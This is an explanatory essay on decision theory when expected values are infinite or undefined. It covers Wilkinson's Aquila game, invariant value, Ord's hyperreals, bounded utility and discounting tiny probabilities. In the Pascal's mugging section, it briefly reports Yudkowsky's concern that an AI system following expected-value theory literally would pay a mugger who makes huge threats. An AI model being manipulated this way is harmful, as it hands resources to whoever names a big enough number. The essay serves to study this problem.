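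Suppose the two chances are exactly equal and there is one cluster to begin with. The statistician David Kendall studied the mathematics of such processes in 1948. After 1,000 average cluster lifetimes, the chance that any life remains is only one in 1,001, but if any does, there are 1,001 clusters on average. The expected number of clusters is therefore still one, as it is at every later time. Each further lifetime adds one cluster-lifetime to the expected total, much as each possible toss adds 1 to the expected payoff in the St Petersburg game. All life is certain to die out eventually, so the total is certain to be finite, but the expected total is infinite.

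Wilkinson gives the full distribution. If each cluster founds new ones at a rate λ and dies out at a rate μ, the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = √(μ/λ) × I₁(2|v|√(μλ)) / (2|v| × e^(|v|(μ+λ))).

I₁ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that for large x grows roughly like e^x/√x. When the two rates are equal, the exponential growth of I₁ cancels the exponential in the denominator. What remains falls in proportion to 1/(|v|√|v|). Wilkinson replaces the complicated formula with a simpler one that has the same kind of tail and calls it the Aquila game:

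p(v) = a/(b + |v|√|v|), where a and b are positive constants.

This tail is heavier than the Cauchy distribution's. Making the threshold a hundred times larger makes a total beyond it only about ten times rarer. With equal rates, the chance of a total above 100 cluster-lifetimes is roughly one in 18, and the chance of a total above 10,000 is roughly one in 177. The expected value is undefined because the positive outcomes contribute positive infinity to it and the negative outcomes contribute negative infinity.

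### Why a small probability is enough

As with the Pasadena game, giving this model any probability above zero leaves your overall expectation undefined, even if you are almost sure that the future has a well-defined expected value.

The effect also appears at much smaller numbers than in the Pasadena game. If the cluster model with equal rates has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, outcomes with totals of up to about 3 × 10^18 cluster-lifetimes are enough to add one cluster-lifetime to the expected total, ignoring whether the lives are good or bad.

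For someone who accepts the three moral claims and no other rule for comparing risks, no available action is then better or worse than any other. Even two breakfast cereals with exactly the same prospects don't count as equally good, because an undefined number isn't equal to itself. Wilkinson finds this absurd and concludes that expected value theory needs a stronger replacement.

### Three doubts about the model

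One objection is that growth can't continue for ever. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this, and that the Aquila game doesn't require endless growth anyway, since it gives no probability to an infinite total. The second point is correct. Life in the model doesn't have to last for ever, but there must be no ceiling on how large the total could be, because any fixed ceiling gives the model a finite average.

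Another doubt concerns disasters that could destroy every cluster at once, such as an exotic physical event that removes the conditions for life everywhere. If the risk were known to be one in a million per cluster lifetime, the expected total with equal rates would be finite, at a million cluster-lifetimes. Wilkinson answers that such disasters may be physically impossible. Since we don't know whether they are, our prospects are a gamble between a world where they can happen and one where they can't, and the second has the Aquila game's heavy tail.

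The expected total can be infinite even if we assign zero probability to such disasters being impossible. For example, it is infinite if the risk is equally likely to be anything between zero and one in a million, because the smallest risks allow such enormous totals.

Finally, good and bad futures may not be equally likely. Wilkinson agrees, and thinks that future people will more likely try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and have a better than even chance of succeeding. The answer is a Skewed Aquila game, with one constant a₁ for positive values and another constant a₂ for negative values:

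p(v) = a₁/(b + |v|√|v|) if v > 0, and a₂/(b + |v|√|v|) if v < 0.

Even if good futures are 99 times as likely as bad ones, the bad ones contribute an infinite negative amount to the expected value. It would be positive infinity only if all the very bad futures had zero probability, and even then it would not help to rank options that all had an expected value of positive infinity.

### How special are the growth rates?

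Wilkinson notes in a footnote that the full distribution has no expected value whenever clusters multiply at least as fast as they die. But it has the Aquila game's tail only when the two rates are exactly equal. The table shows what happens when the rates differ slightly, for a future that starts from a single cluster, ignoring whether the lives are good or bad.

| Founding rate compared with death rate | Chance that life never dies out | Expected total, in cluster lifetimes |
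|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | 0 | 100 |
| equal | 0 | infinite, though every possible total is finite |
| 1% higher | about 1% | infinite, because the total itself may be infinite |

In the bottom row, the expectation is undefined because there is some chance of an infinitely good total and some chance of an infinitely bad one. Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside because they raise a separate problem. Tarsney and Wilkinson explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value and our actions have only finite effects, nothing we do can change the total. Without the infinite totals, the remaining totals in the bottom row have a finite average.

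There is no reason for the two rates to be exactly the same, which looks like a serious weakness, but uncertainty about the rates largely repairs it. Suppose we know only that the founding rate is below the death rate, with every gap from 0% to 1% equally likely. The expected total is 100 cluster-lifetimes for a gap of 1%, 1,000 for a gap of 0.1% and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01%. Averaged over all the gaps, it is infinite, even though life is certain to die out in every case. The tail is then about as heavy as that of the Cauchy distribution, which is lighter than the Aquila game's but still too heavy for a finite average. To avoid this result, we would have to be sure that the rates are not very close, and it is hard to see what could make us sure.

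### Can we give unlimited growth zero probability?

The assumption that there is no ceiling is harder to defend. The accelerating expansion of the universe isolates the clusters, as the model requires, but it also puts most of the universe out of reach. Once a cluster is isolated, it can only use the matter and energy it already has, so it can't keep founding new isolated clusters.

Wilkinson mentions that a civilisation might get past this limit by creating new "baby universes" and settling them. Some physicists have argued that black holes or processes like those in the early universe could make this possible. Wilkinson says the science is far from settled but calls the idea a live possibility. Much of the case for unlimited growth therefore rests on very speculative physics.

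That would be a strong reason to give the model a small probability. Giving it zero probability is a much bolder claim. Wilkinson allows that someone might know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, and one could likewise claim to know that the supply of energy is limited. But most of us would hesitate to say we know what every future physicist will find impossible.

A better reply uses another of Wilkinson's own remarks about the Pasadena game. It may be dogmatic to rule out any particular outcome, but ruling out a particular probability distribution is less clearly dogmatic. Suppose someone gives a total above V cluster-lifetimes a probability of 1/V², for every V above 1. This person thinks arbitrarily large totals are possible, but their expected total is 2 cluster-lifetimes.

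If this person gave the model with equal rates even one chance in a trillion, their probabilities would have to be higher than 1/V² for all totals above about 150 million cluster-lifetimes. So they are in effect certain that the model is wrong. They might defend this by saying that no evidence bears on the probabilities of such vast totals, so the probabilities are a matter of choice, and it is sensible to choose ones that allow a decision. Wilkinson concedes something like this about the Pasadena game when he says that, given the dire results, perhaps rationality doesn't require us to consider every possible distribution.

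But an actual mechanism for reaching such totals deserves to be taken more seriously than a game invented to cause trouble. Someone who is unsure about the growth rates, the physics and the risk of universal disasters will find it hard to say which of these they should be certain about. The argument also doesn't require a precise probability for the model. If someone's imprecise probability runs from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the expected value is undefined at every point in that range. The matter is left open only if the range includes zero.

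With a ceiling, the expected value is defined but gives little guidance, because its size depends mostly on how high the ceiling is, which nobody knows. In the model with equal rates, raising the ceiling a hundredfold raises the average total about tenfold. If good futures are somewhat more likely than bad ones, the expected value is positive and rises in the same way.

Giving up impartiality doesn't reliably make the expected value finite. Suppose we give each year's value 1% less weight than the previous year's. With equal rates, the expected number of clusters stays constant, so the discounted total is finite. But if there is any chance that the number of clusters will grow by more than 1% a year forever, the discounted expectation is again infinite or undefined. In the forum debate, Cotton-Barratt made the same point about any fixed discount rate and futures with "crazy growth rates".

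### Does this affect everyday choices?

Many people will feel that there must be a mistake in the reasoning from this model to the claim that saving a child is no better than doing nothing. They can accept everything about the model and still reject that reasoning, because the claim follows only if we must first work out the expected value of each option separately and then compare the two numbers.

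Often we can compare the options directly. A commenter under *Proving too much* wrote the values of two actions as X + Z and Y + Z, where Z is the part they share. If Z is the same in both cases, we can ignore it and compare the expected values of X and Y, even when Z has no expected value. For example, a rescue that does not change the distant future makes every possible outcome better by one life.

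As the commenter admits, however, real actions almost always affect the distant future. The child you save will meet people, may have children, and will change who is born later. The two options then lead to different distant futures, even if our evidence supports the same probabilities for both. If we treat these futures as two separate draws from the Aquila game, their difference has no expected value either. We could instead match the two futures as closely as possible and compare what is left. We can't use the model to decide which method is right, because that is a question about decision theory.

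The problem also affects only comparisons that rank options by the total value of all lives, in every place and time. A family deciding whether to insure its house compares its own possible losses, which have an upper limit. A health charity that counts the lives it saves this year also gets a finite number. Neither calculation adds up the value of the whole future, so the problem doesn't affect them.

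Longtermists can't do the same, because they want to compare the value of the whole future. In the example of the $10,000 gift, the three lives that the malaria charity would save are only the gift's short-run effect. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that once we include indirect effects, the malaria gift has no defined expected value either. If Wilkinson's model has any chance of being right, expected value alone can't show whether the gift to AI safety or the gift to the malaria charity is better.

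## Can expected-value theory be extended to rank such futures?

Several philosophers have looked for a risk-neutral rule that agrees with expected value wherever it exists but can also rank options that have none. The hardest options to rank are those with some chance of the Aquila game, Wilkinson's model of a future whose good and bad outcomes both have very heavy tails.

### Five test cases

Wilkinson tests the proposed rules on five simplified choices. In each, the long-run future is either an Aquila game or a skewed version in which good and bad futures are not equally likely.

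1. **No change.** Someone chooses between two breakfast cereals and has no evidence that either affects the distant future. The options should come out equally good.
2. **Improving the present.** Someone can save a child's life, which adds a fixed amount s to every possible outcome. Saving the child should be better.
3. **Improving the future.** A campaign for better political institutions makes it slightly more likely that future lives will be good, if there are any. Campaigning should be better.
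4. **Reducing extinction risk.** Someone can raise the probability that life survives to have a long-run future at all. Extinction counts as zero. If good and bad futures are equally likely, a higher chance of survival should make no difference. It should be an improvement if good futures are more likely, and a change for the worse if bad ones are.
5. **Several changes at once.** Money spent on preventing pandemics can't also help poor people today, and preventing them may both lower the risk of extinction and make future lives better.

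The fifth case often has no obvious right answer. Wilkinson still wants a rule that gives an answer, because most attempts to influence the distant future have several effects at once.

### Comparing two options directly

Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) proposes comparing two options by taking the difference between their payoffs in each possible state of the world, then averaging those differences. The Altadena game always pays one unit more than the Pasadena game, so its relative expectation over the Pasadena game is 1.

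The differences need not all favour the same option. Vallentyne and Lauwers take the St Petersburg game, lower the first prize by 0.2 and raise every other prize by 1. The new game is 0.2 worse half the time and 1 better the other half, so it is better by 0.4 on average.

This method requires both games to use the same coin. Meacham points out in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that it fails if the Altadena and Pasadena games use separate coins. Any result of one coin can then occur with any result of the other, and the positive differences in payoff add up to infinity while the negative ones add up to minus infinity. It would be strange if using a second coin meant that Altadena was no longer the better game.

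Meacham's solution is to match outcomes by rank. The worst results of one option go with the worst results of the other, the median with the median, and so on up to the best. This uses each option's quantile function v(P), which gives, for each probability P, the value that the option has probability P of not exceeding. The relative expectation of option X over option Y is then

RE(X, Y) = ∫₀¹ (v_X(P) − v_Y(P)) dP.

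Suppose option Y's value is the position of a laser spot that follows the Cauchy distribution, so its quantile function is tan(π(P − ½)). Option X's value is the position of a different laser's spot, which has the same distribution, plus 5.

| P | Option Y | Option X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −31.8 | −26.8 | 5 |
| 25% | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 31.8 | 36.8 | 5 |

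The difference is 5 at every P, so X is better by 5. If we had instead subtracted one spot's actual position from the other's, the result would have had a Cauchy distribution twice as wide, with no average.

Matching by rank gives the right answer in the first three test cases. Two cereals with the same prospects have the same quantile function, so the difference is zero. Saving the child is better by s. The campaign raises the value at every P, so it is also better, by an infinite amount.

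The method fails in the fourth case. Suppose life has a 60% chance of surviving under X and a 50% chance under Y, and survival leads to an ordinary Aquila game in both. Very good and very bad outcomes are then both 1.2 times as likely under X. In the Aquila game's tail, a total 100 times larger is only 10 times rarer, so raising the chance by a factor of 1.2 multiplies each extreme quantile by 1.2², or 1.44. X is therefore about 44% better than Y at the 99.9th percentile and about 44% worse at the 0.1th. The integral is undefined because the gaps in X's favour add up to infinity towards the top end, and so do the gaps against it towards the bottom.

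The same thing happens when we compare the Pasadena game with doing nothing, because subtracting zero from the game leaves it unchanged. Meacham thinks this is a fairly mild problem, since it isn't obvious which of the two is better. Wilkinson considers it more serious, because every choice that affects humanity's chance of survival has the same form. That objection seems fair if the Aquila model is even roughly right, since whether to spend money on preventing extinction is one of the main questions people want such a rule to answer.

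### Averaging over many plays

In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Kenny Easwaran suggested a different approach, in which the value of playing a game once might depend on its average payoff over many plays.

If a game has a finite expected value, the average payout settles at that value in the long run with probability 1. The Pasadena game's average never settles, because enormous wins and losses keep moving it. But these become rare enough that, after a very large number of plays, the average is very likely to be close to 0.69, the sum of the terms in the order of the tosses. Easwaran calls such a number a weak expectation. After enough plays, someone who paid slightly more than 0.69 per play would almost certainly have lost money overall, and someone who paid slightly less would almost certainly be ahead.

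Vallentyne and Lauwers give a test for which games have a finite weak expectation. Take a number x and multiply it by the probability that the payoff is larger than x in size, ignoring its sign. This product must shrink to zero as x grows. (The average with all larger payoffs set to zero must also approach a limit.)

- In the Pasadena game, a payoff larger than 2^n/n in size has a probability of 1/2^n. The product is 1/n, which shrinks to zero.
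- For the Cauchy distribution, the product approaches 2/π, or about 0.64.
- For the Aquila game, the product grows in proportion to the square root of x.

The Aquila game therefore has no weak expectation. Repeated play makes the problem worse, because the average of 100 plays is spread about 100 times as widely as the result of one. Easwaran's method values each option separately, so it can't even rank the two cereals as equally good, and it doesn't rank the options in any of the five cases.

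Vallentyne and Lauwers combine the two ideas by taking the weak expectation of the difference between two options. This helps if saving the child adds the same amount to every state of the world, but it doesn't help with extinction, because the difference between surviving and not surviving is an Aquila game.

Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. This objection is particularly serious for the future of life, which will happen only once.

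### Cutting equal slices off both ends

The rule that Wilkinson favours first appeared in an earlier paper, Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*. It values an option in three steps.

1. Arrange the option's outcomes from worst to best, using its quantile function.
2. Leave out a slice of probability ε at each end, say the worst 1% and the best 1%, and integrate over the rest.
3. Make ε smaller and smaller. If the result approaches a limit, that limit is the option's invariant value.

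In symbols,

IV(X) = lim(ε→0) ∫ v_X(P) dP, with P running from ε to 1 − ε.

If an option has an expected value, its invariant value is the same number. The Pasadena game's invariant value equals its weak expectation, 0.69. In the Aquila game, the two halves cancel for every ε, so the invariant value is zero. Adding s to every outcome changes it to s.

A skewed Aquila game in which good futures are more likely has an invariant value of positive infinity, whatever the size of the skew. Invariant value therefore can't help decide whether to campaign, since both options have the same infinite value. To compare such options, Wilkinson also applies the cut to the difference between their quantile functions. The relative invariant value is the limit of the integral of v_X(P) − v_Y(P) from ε to 1 − ε as ε approaches 0. X is at least as good as Y if this limit is zero or more.

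For Aquila games with the same basic shape, the ranking depends mostly on G, the overall probability that life survives and has a good future, and B, the probability that it survives and has a bad one. If we leave out slices of size ε, the good tail adds an amount proportional to G²/ε and the bad tail subtracts an amount proportional to B²/ε. (The squares come from the same feature of the tail as the factor of 1.44 above.) As ε shrinks, the advantage of the option with the larger G² − B² grows without limit. The table shows how much better X, the option that makes the change, is than Y.

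| Test case | Relative expectation, matched by rank | Relative invariant value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Improving the present | s | s |
| Improving the future | +∞ | +∞ |
| Reducing extinction risk, good and bad futures equally likely | undefined | 0 |
| Reducing extinction risk, good futures more likely | undefined | +∞ |
| Reducing extinction risk, bad futures more likely | undefined | −∞ |
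| Several changes at once | undefined if good and bad futures both become more likely | +∞ if G² − B² rises, −∞ if it falls |

If G² − B² stays the same in the last row, smaller effects such as s determine the ranking. Relative invariant value therefore gives a ranking in all five cases, and it matches intuition wherever intuition is clear. Meacham's full theory, which combines matching by rank with a different way of cutting off extreme outcomes, can also handle all five.

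### The loss of independence

Expected-value theory obeys an axiom called independence. If X is better than Y, then a coin toss between X and some third option Z is better than a coin toss between Y and Z. The usual reasoning is that if the coin selects Z, you get Z whichever toss you chose, so only the other outcome should matter.

Invariant value violates this axiom, as two hypothetical policies show. Policy X gives life a 50% chance of surviving, and 90% of the futures in which life survives are good. Policy Y raises the chance of survival to 60%, but only 80% of the futures in which life survives are good.

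- For X, G is 0.45 and B is 0.05, so G² − B² is 0.200.
- For Y, G is 0.48 and B is 0.12, so G² − B² is 0.216, and Y is better.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the chosen policy takes effect. If the coin lands tails, life is certain to survive and an ordinary Aquila game follows, whichever policy was chosen. For X, G and B become 0.475 and 0.275, which gives 0.150. For Y, they become 0.49 and 0.31, which gives 0.144. X is now better than Y, although the same possibility was added to both policies.

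Wilkinson replies with an impossibility result. Any theory that satisfies independence in full generality must violate at least one of several other conditions, which together seem just as plausible.

A later proposal by Easwaran, which cuts off the ends differently, helps to explain the conflict. It counts only outcomes with values between −n and n, and then lets n grow. Comparing two options this way at every n would preserve independence, because each average is a sum of values weighted by probabilities. Policy X would then beat policy Y both with and without the coin toss.

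But cutting by size can go wrong when every payoff rises by the same amount, as Meacham warns. For example, a symmetric St Petersburg game pays 4 or −4 with a probability of 1/4 each, 8 or −8 with a probability of 1/8 each, and so on. The wins and losses cancel at every cutoff, so the game's value is zero. If every payoff then rises by 1, a cutoff at 1,024 includes the loss of 1,023 but not the matching win of 1,025, so the average is slightly below zero. A cutoff at 1,100 includes both, and the average is almost exactly 1. As the cutoff grows, the average keeps jumping between about 0 and about 1, so it has no limit, even though the new game is plainly better by 1. Invariant value gives the correct difference of 1, while Easwaran has to add a condition that excludes such games.

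### Is the cut arbitrary?

In Wilkinson's account, a second objection is that the choice to start at the median and move outwards at equal speed is arbitrary. We could instead start a third of the way along and move towards the top twice as fast as towards the bottom. The same problem arises when the Pasadena series is rearranged.

The value depends on how much probability we cut from each end. If we always cut twice as much from the top as from the bottom, the Cauchy distribution's value falls from zero to about −0.22, but the Aquila game's falls from zero to negative infinity. With the same cuts, a skewed Aquila game would need more than about a 59% chance of a good future to avoid a value of negative infinity.

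Wilkinson answers that only equal slices always give the intuitive result for symmetric options. If an option's outcomes are spread symmetrically around some value v, a risk-neutral person should be indifferent between that option and getting v for certain.

This is a good reason to prefer equal slices, at least for someone who already finds expected value plausible. It is a weaker reason for skewed futures, which have no symmetry to preserve, so we have to trust that a method that works for symmetric options still works. The result there depends on outcomes so extreme that we are unlikely to find evidence of how the two tails compare.

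### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Ord instead changes the number system, using the hyperreal numbers in place of a single positive infinity. The hyperreals include infinitely many infinite numbers of different sizes, as well as infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than any ordinary number except zero itself.

An endless list of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal number. The running totals of an endless sum form such a list. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … the totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls the hyperreal number they represent ω. For 2 + 2 + 2 + … they are 2, 4, 6, …, which represent 2ω. Adding or multiplying two hyperreal numbers means adding or multiplying their lists item by item.

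Different lists represent the same number if they agree at enough positions. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which sets of positions count as enough, and there are many ultrafilters to choose from. The choice doesn't affect the two sums above, but the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … can be either −ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2. Ord treats a claim as definitely true only if it holds for every ultrafilter.

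To value the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the prizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding each one multiplied by its probability. Only the prizes 2, 4, 8 and so on have any probability, and each adds 1. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on, so the total at prize N is ⌊log₂ N⌋, which is log₂ N rounded down. At a million, for example, the total is only 19. The game is therefore worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinite but very small compared with ω.

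Under Ord's method, a one-half chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it for certain. The Cauchy distribution gets a mean of zero, because the integral runs from −ω to ω. The order of adding still matters: the St Petersburg game is worth ω if its outcomes are added toss by toss, but ⌊log₂ ω⌋ if they are added in order of size. Ord acknowledges this and adopts the order of size as part of the method.

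The new values break another axiom, called continuity. Suppose one option is better than a second, which is better than a third. According to the axiom, a gamble that gives a small enough chance of the best option, and otherwise the worst, is worse than the middle one. But this fails if the best option is an eternity of happiness worth ω, the middle one is a ticket for the St Petersburg game worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, and the worst is nothing. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the eternity is worth ω divided by a trillion, which is far more than the ticket, and the gamble remains better at any ordinary probability above zero. Ord thinks we could either give up the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities. A 1/ω chance of the eternity would be worth only 1, which is less than the ticket.

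Continuity can fail even when every prize is finite. A gamble that offers any positive real probability of playing the St Petersburg game, and 50 otherwise, has infinite expected value, so it beats a sure 100. Invariant value has the same consequence.

Ord points out that someone who valued a St Petersburg ticket at ⌊log₂ ω⌋ should be willing to give up a sure outcome of that value for the ticket, but would then be certain to win only a finite prize and regret the trade. Ord's best guess is that we have to accept this in infinite cases.

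The other difficulty is that doubling every payoff doesn't always double the value. With doubled prizes, the St Petersburg game is worth 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, which is 2 short of double. Ord suggests fixing this by adding up outcomes along the quantile function, much as Wilkinson does, and hopes that value would then be proportional to both payoffs and probabilities. But it would not be proportional to probabilities for a skewed Aquila game, because halving the chance of playing halves both G and B, and so quarters G² − B². The fix would therefore bring back the problem with independence.

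Ord concedes that the hyperreal numbers add little if we only want to rank options, because we could compare the running totals of two options and prefer the one that eventually stays ahead. The hyperreals are more useful for measuring how much better one option is than another, or for using an option's value in a further calculation. Ord also uses them to argue that infinite expectations are no reason to put an upper limit on utility.

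### A slight improvement beats any certain gain

Suppose good futures are already more likely than bad ones, and we can either save a billion lives today or make a good future very slightly more likely. Relative invariant value ranks the second option higher. This is true for any finite number of lives and any increase in probability above zero.

The gain comes entirely from extremely unlikely outcomes. Suppose that, in the cluster model with equal founding and death rates, life is certain to survive to the model's starting point and someone raises the probability of a good future by one in a billion. The table shows how much that increase is worth before the slices shrink to zero.

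| Slice left out at each end | Gain, in cluster lifetimes |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.0000006 |
| One in a billion | 0.6 |
| One in 10^15 | about 640,000 |

Wilkinson calls the result surprising but doubts that any faithful extension of expected value can avoid it. The difference between the two options resembles a St Petersburg game, which a risk-neutral person must prefer to any finite amount. Ord's method ranks the options the same way, because a skewed Aquila game has infinite value and a billion lives do not. Wilkinson's conclusion is conditional, however, because the real future may require models far more complicated than the Aquila game, and some of those may produce distributions that even relative invariant value can't rank.

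The rule is also extremely sensitive to the estimated chance that a surviving civilisation has a good future. At 50.1%, any reduction in the risk of extinction is better than every finite gain, while at 49.9% the same reduction is worse than every finite loss.

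## Should value be bounded, or tiny probabilities ignored?

Relative invariant value and Ord's method both rank raising the probability of a good future by one in a billion above saving a billion lives today. People who can't accept that ranking usually give up risk neutrality. Some cap utility, so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount. Others ignore outcomes that are improbable enough. The thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging makes both ideas tempting.

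### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than a reasonable person's doubt because, as in de Blanc's theorems, a slightly longer description can specify a vastly larger number. Even if the probability that the stranger is telling the truth had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, the expected number of deaths would still be practically 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky would keep the five dollars and suspect the theory, but he feared that an AI system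 built to follow the theory literally would pay.

Nick Bostrom's 2009 version involves a reward instead of a threat. In Russell's retelling (*Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, 2022), a man in a dark alley offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the man will deliver, the expected gain is 1,000 days. If Pascal were more sceptical, the man could name a larger number.

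One commenter under Yudkowsky's post replied that the stranger might equally kill the people because the victim paid. This helps only if killing them for payment is exactly as probable as killing them for refusal, since any difference is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability that you can affect a huge number of people as that number rises. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also apply to hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously.

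The problem also arises without a swindler. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions affect it. In Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria with certainty or on research that has a minute chance of letting life continue forever in the distant future.

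According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the term applies only when the stakes are high and the probability is tiny, so people are mistaken when they use it, as they sometimes do, for any argument about high stakes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of killing everyone, taking precautions is ordinary prudence.

### Putting a limit on utility

Suppose an outcome of value x has utility x/(|x| + K), where K is a large positive number. Utility then always lies between −1 and 1, and an outcome of value K has utility 1/2. An average of numbers between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1, so every option has a finite expected utility, including the Pasadena game and the Aquila game.

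The limit on utility also weakens the mugger's threat. If the threat has one chance in a quadrillion of being real, it can't change expected utility by more than two quadrillionths, however many people the stranger mentions. But if K is large enough, five dollars is worth even less than that, and the victim should still pay.

The choice of K also determines whether to try to influence the far future. The table applies this utility function to a St Petersburg ticket and, under the same assumptions about the cluster model as before, to a one-in-a-billion rise in the probability of a good future. Each entry is the sure gain that would be equally good.

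| K | St Petersburg ticket, in units of prize value | Better odds of a good future, in cluster lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 39 | 0.002 |
| 10^18 | 59 | 1.8 |
| 10^24 | 79 | 1,800 |

The price of the ticket changes little with K, but the value of better odds rises a thousandfold for every millionfold increase in K. Expected utility theory does not determine which row is right.

The economist Robert Aumann gave an independent reason to want a limit, which Lehmann reports in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If utility had no upper limit, then for any chance of winning above zero, some prize would be good enough that a person should give up a long and happy life for a gamble in which losing means death. Aumann found this very unreasonable. His argument is persuasive about a single life, where it is hard to imagine what the prize could be, but less so about the number of lives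 saved, because the millionth person has as much to lose as the first.

Some people also argue that value should be bounded because Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility, imply that utility is bounded. But *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) shows how to extend such systems to unbounded utility with a different continuity condition, so the axioms don't settle whether value should be bounded.

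### What the limit costs

Suppose x is the number of lives saved and K is ten billion. Saving ten trillion people instead of one trillion raises utility by about 0.009, as much as saving the first 90 million. A planner who could save one trillion people for certain would refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of saving ten trillion and a 1% chance of saving nobody.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which the outcome depends on a coin toss. Option A gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 happy years on heads, but one second more of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper limit, A is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

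A limit on the utility of the whole world also makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. If happy lives in distant galaxies have a total value of 99K, saving a life here adds only a ten-thousandth as much utility as it would if the rest of the universe had a value of zero. Beckstead and Thomas think it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because things once went well in remote galaxies.

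Limits on utility can even favour long shots. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, utility is already near its maximum, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it may be better to help just a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

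Utility must also have a lower limit, or the expected utility of a future that might be very bad could be negative infinity. Near that limit, even much more suffering barely lowers utility. This is probably the hardest consequence to accept, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many others have already suffered.

Defenders can answer that utility measures attitudes to risk, and that each life keeps its full value. This answer is consistent and correctly ranks outcomes when no risk is involved. But it resolves only one of the examples above, the comparison of ten trillion lives with one trillion, because the others are all choices under risk.

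### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who raised the problem behind the St Petersburg game, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has revived the idea and calls it Nicolausian discounting. Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but we only live once. Someone who takes a thousand independent one-in-a-million gambles has about a 0.1% chance of ever winning.

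Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so a policy of taking such gambles can benefit the group even if most members never win. This argument works for gambles that many people can take separately, but it doesn't help with a single shared future, or with odds of 1 in 10^100, unless there are vastly more decision-makers than we know of.

The simplest form of the rule has a technical flaw, because we can always divide an outcome into more detailed, less likely ones. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a coin toss gives someone ten happy years on heads. Those years could go in ten million equally likely ways. Each has a probability of one in 20 million, so the rule ignores them all and the offer counts as worthless.

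Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. They call this tail discounting. It resembles invariant value, except that the slices stay the same size instead of shrinking to zero. The remaining outcomes always have a finite average, even for the Aquila game.

But the size of the slice is arbitrary, and it matters a lot. In the cluster model, slices of different sizes gave very different gains. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on LessWrong, looks for a principled threshold, though some arbitrariness remains by its own account.

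Any sharp threshold also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. Suppose one option could create 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold, and another could create one good life with a probability just above it. The first option would be no better than the second, even if the probabilities differed by less than a trillionth of a per cent. A vague threshold might make this less extreme, but it would give no clear answer in the cases where people most need one.

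We can divide actions finely as well as outcomes. Suppose each of a thousand safety measures lowers the risk of a disaster by one in ten million. A rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore each measure, but together they lower the risk by one in 10,000. We therefore have to decide whether to apply the rule to the measures one at a time or together, a problem that also arises in voting. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat longtermism.

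### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas's main argument applies both to bounding value and to ignoring tiny probabilities. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the prize by ten in exchange for a slightly lower chance of getting it. In their version, each trade multiplies the chance by 0.999, so after 50,000 trades almost no chance remains. With 0.99 instead, the chance becomes tiny after fewer trades.

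| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 90% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | about 1 in 7 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies expected years of life by 9.9. But someone who accepts all 5,000 trades has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. There are three ways to respond.

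- **Be reckless.** Accept every trade. However small the chance, some finite prize is large enough to make it better than any sure gain.
- **Be timid.** Refuse some trade, even though the chance falls only slightly and the devil could raise the prize as much as you like.
- **Give up transitivity.** Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

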